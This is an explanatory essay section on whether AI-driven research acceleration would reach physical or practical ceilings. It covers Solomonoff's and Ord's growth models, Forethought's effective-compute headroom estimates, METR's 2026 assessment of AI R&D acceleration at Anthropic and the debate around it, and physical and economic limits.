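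The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems design computer chips, and every doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 46.5 months, as before, and make the chips 32 times faster. The sixth takes a full month. At the four-year mark, when the original model reaches infinity, the chips are 64 times faster than at the start. Growth is exponential from then on, with speed doubling every month, and a year later the chips are about 260,000 times faster than at the start.

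Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the program that feeds it instructions. Improving a model's main training takes months, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet chip printing could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains if the slow parts stayed the same.

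He also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. A could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on for ever without reaching infinity in finite time, so this pattern doesn't show that A is on a hyperbola. Whether a process would reach infinity depends on how it behaves at every level of A, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

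### Four phases and six kinds of ceiling

If each round multiplies A by a similar factor, Ord expects an explosion to have four phases, which he numbers from zero:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at human speed |
| 1 | AI does more of it and the rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all of it and the rounds stop getting shorter | Exponential, at machine speed |
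| 3 | AI nears its ceiling | Slows and flattens |

Only the last phase gives any sign of the ceiling. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, which would fit phase 1 but would also fit a one-time gain from reasoning models. If each round instead added a fixed amount, phase 2 would be a straight line.

Ord lists six things that could set the ceiling:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
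- The resources within reach may limit it. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack information that people rarely write down.
- The first systems in the loop may have flaws that stall it before any of the other limits matter.

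A successor technology could get past the limits of silicon or of neural networks. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the Lindy rule to estimate how soon one might arrive. Counting from large language models, which date from 2017, the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Counting from modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, it gives the same chance within about five years. The estimate depends on the choice of landmark, as with Modis's milestones. The essay also argues that companies could apply a new method at once with the computers they already own. That is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips, but one that needs new hardware could take longer. IBM spent more than a decade developing thin-film heads for disk drives before it could sell them.

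### Forethought's estimate of the headroom

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to put a number on the ceiling. It uses "effective compute", which counts both the amount of computation and how well software uses it. Software that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. The estimates are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

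| Source of growth | Arithmetic | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the brain, plus 4 to 10 beyond it | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, against 10¹³ in 2025 | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production on Earth | 100 times the share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy | 5 | 23 |
| Solar power in space | A billion times the energy again | 9 | 32 |

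The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. In March 2025, when GPT-6 did not exist, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, based on repeating the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would use 10⁵ times as many as a person does, so better software could gain five orders of magnitude before it matched the brain's efficiency. It could then go further, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not optimise the brain for modern research. Forethought estimates this further gain at four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, and takes the midpoint of 12.

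This is the weakest of the four estimates. If the reference model had needed only 10²⁷ operations, the first step would have been three orders of magnitude. Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, implies about 2 × 10²⁵ over thirty years, which would reduce the estimate by more than one order of magnitude. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which gave the newborn brain much of its structure. This omission does not lower the ceiling, because a good design has to be discovered only once, but the discovery might take a great deal of computation. The largest uncertainty is the gain beyond the brain, which is a judgement with a millionfold range.

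The chip estimate assumes that a calculation on 8-bit numbers erases only about ten bits, which puts Landauer's limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Counting the gate operations in real circuits, as in the section on chips, reduces the possible improvement to about five orders of magnitude, and present kinds of chips can achieve only about two of those.

Forethought's figure for production on Earth combines two steps. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power could then raise total energy use 3,000-fold. The second step is too generous, because 3,000 times the world's average energy use of about 20 trillion watts is roughly two-thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Panels with 25% efficiency covering a tenth of the planet, or about a third of its land area, would supply about 120 times present energy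 use. Together with the hundredfold rise in AI's share, that gives growth of four orders of magnitude. The estimate for space is simpler, since the Sun emits several billion times as much power as Forethought assumes for the Earth.

Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and leaves out cost, regulation and diminishing returns. But even if software and chips improved by half as many orders of magnitude as Forethought estimates, effective compute would still rise a billionfold. A ceiling on effective compute is very unlikely to stop AI progress soon.

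### From computation to capability

Past progress gives a rough idea of what the headroom might make possible. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a plausible paragraph, and GPT-4, released in 2023, could pass many university exams. Training GPT-4 took about four orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-2, and better software probably added the equivalent of about two more. Twelve orders of magnitude of headroom would allow two more increases of that size in effective compute, even if companies built no more chips.

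One problem with this conversion is that capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can say how large the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was or whether the next six orders of magnitude would bring a step of the same size. Ord illustrates this with chess. Every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially, by a third each year.

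Ord points out that even if effective compute went to infinity, AI systems might remain weak at work that a program cannot score. Their performance on that work could level off, perhaps below the human level.

Counting AI workers avoids the need for a scale of intelligence. Once an AI system can do a job as well as a person, a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency lets the same electricity run a hundred times as many copies. Present kinds of chips could improve by that much. This calculation applies only to jobs that AI can already do, and the extra copies are useful only if there is enough separate work for them.

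### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

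The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR made these estimates:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
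| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

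Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could also fit a one-time jump in progress with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. That would be a level effect, whereas Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a lasting rise in the growth rate. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

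The index is another source of doubt. The claim that Anthropic made two years' progress in one depends on extending the old trend in a straight line to scores that no model had reached at the time. Whether that line is the right comparison depends on how the index spaces its scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

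Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress, whether the doubling is observed or expected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the doubling threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

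### What a twofold speed-up implies about the loop

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from software and partly from larger training runs. If each used to supply half the gains, and training runs are growing no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

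Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour has increased, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra first estimates four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in their own productivity, but such self-estimates are weak support for a calculation this uncertain.

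Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two questions that readers of the assessment tended to merge: how soon AI will do all AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. He changed his view a lot on the first, because AI was already better at research than he had thought and was improving faster. He changed his view only moderately on the second.

Davidson divided the loop into three links. Better models have to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research even if computing power does not keep up, and more research has to produce better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He raised his estimate of the second somewhat, because Anthropic's progress had doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. The third looked slightly stronger to him, partly because a new training method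 had made progress easier. He concluded that it "still could go either way".

The second link is the most disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays on its old path, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour. If compute for experiments also triples, it takes three times the labour. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

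His objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because it concerns compute for experiments, which companies can expand separately. But it weakens Davidson's argument on the second link. If Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew faster, its progress does not show that extra labour can overcome a shortage of compute. Outsiders cannot determine how much that compute grew without the redacted data.

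The loop would also slow as new ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers kept density rising at a steady rate only by hiring ever more researchers. Faster AI progress would need research labour to grow even faster than that. Hiring cannot supply this growth, so each generation of models has to provide a larger gain in labour than the last. Otherwise, growth can fall back towards its old rate while AI is still far below any physical ceiling.

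### Limits in the physical world

Even if software improved without limit, building factories and power stations and running medical trials would still take time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automating AI research would quickly lead to systems far better than human experts. Forecasters often add that such systems would produce molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, but few people have studied how hard those technologies are to build.

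Epoch AI recommends working out specific cases. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Such calculations can show that something is possible but not when it will happen, and the same is true of Forethought's ceiling on energy.

Solar panels produced an average of about 0.3 trillion watts in 2025. Covering a tenth of the Earth with panels would raise that to about 2,350 trillion watts, which would take 13 doublings. Total capacity has doubled about every two and a half years since 2010, and at that pace 13 doublings would take 32 years. Epoch AI describes a design by the researcher Damon Binder for a simple solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks. If it doubled every month, the same expansion would take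 just over a year. The estimated time for the physical expansion therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly machines can build more machines, and nobody has demonstrated anything close to Binder's rate.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program, also applies to research. If clinical trials take half of a drug's development time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, development is only twice as fast. AI might shorten the trials too, for instance by picking better candidates, but it can't make patients respond sooner.

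In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products built on them and from the spread of those products. Methods can improve rapidly, they argue, but people, firms and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Anthropic's experience suggests that a software company can reorganise much faster, but an AI company is an especially favourable case, and hospitals or power grids may change at a pace closer to that of the factories.

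### Whether the plateau would be transformative

The size of AI's level effect depends on what AI can do when its capabilities level off and how much of the economy it reaches.

Suppose that AI sped up research in every field threefold, that new products followed at the same pace, and that AI then improved no further. If productivity rises by equal yearly amounts, as Philippon found, the yearly addition to US productivity would triple, raising its growth rate from about 0.8% to 2.4%, roughly the rate of the late 1940s. This would be a large change, similar to the break around 1930, but the pace would have been familiar to people who lived through the post-war decades.

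AI that could do nearly all human work, including physical work through robots, would have a much larger effect. Economists often argue that it could raise world growth above 30% a year. At 30%, output rises tenfold in under nine years. Even if growth then stopped, that tenfold rise would be more than half as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the entire rise in income from 1300 to 2100 on Gordon's path. Epoch AI warns that output is a poor measure of such a change, since real GDP growth could fall under full automation. But a society in which machines did nearly all the work would meet the definition of a transformative outcome whatever happened to measured output.

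Neither case requires anything close to 32 orders of magnitude, or even the 12 that Forethought allows for software. Both require AI to become good at work that a program cannot easily check, and the second also requires very large numbers of capable robots. Narayanan and Kapoor's slower path could also be transformative, since they compare AI with technologies such as electricity, but they expect the change to take decades.
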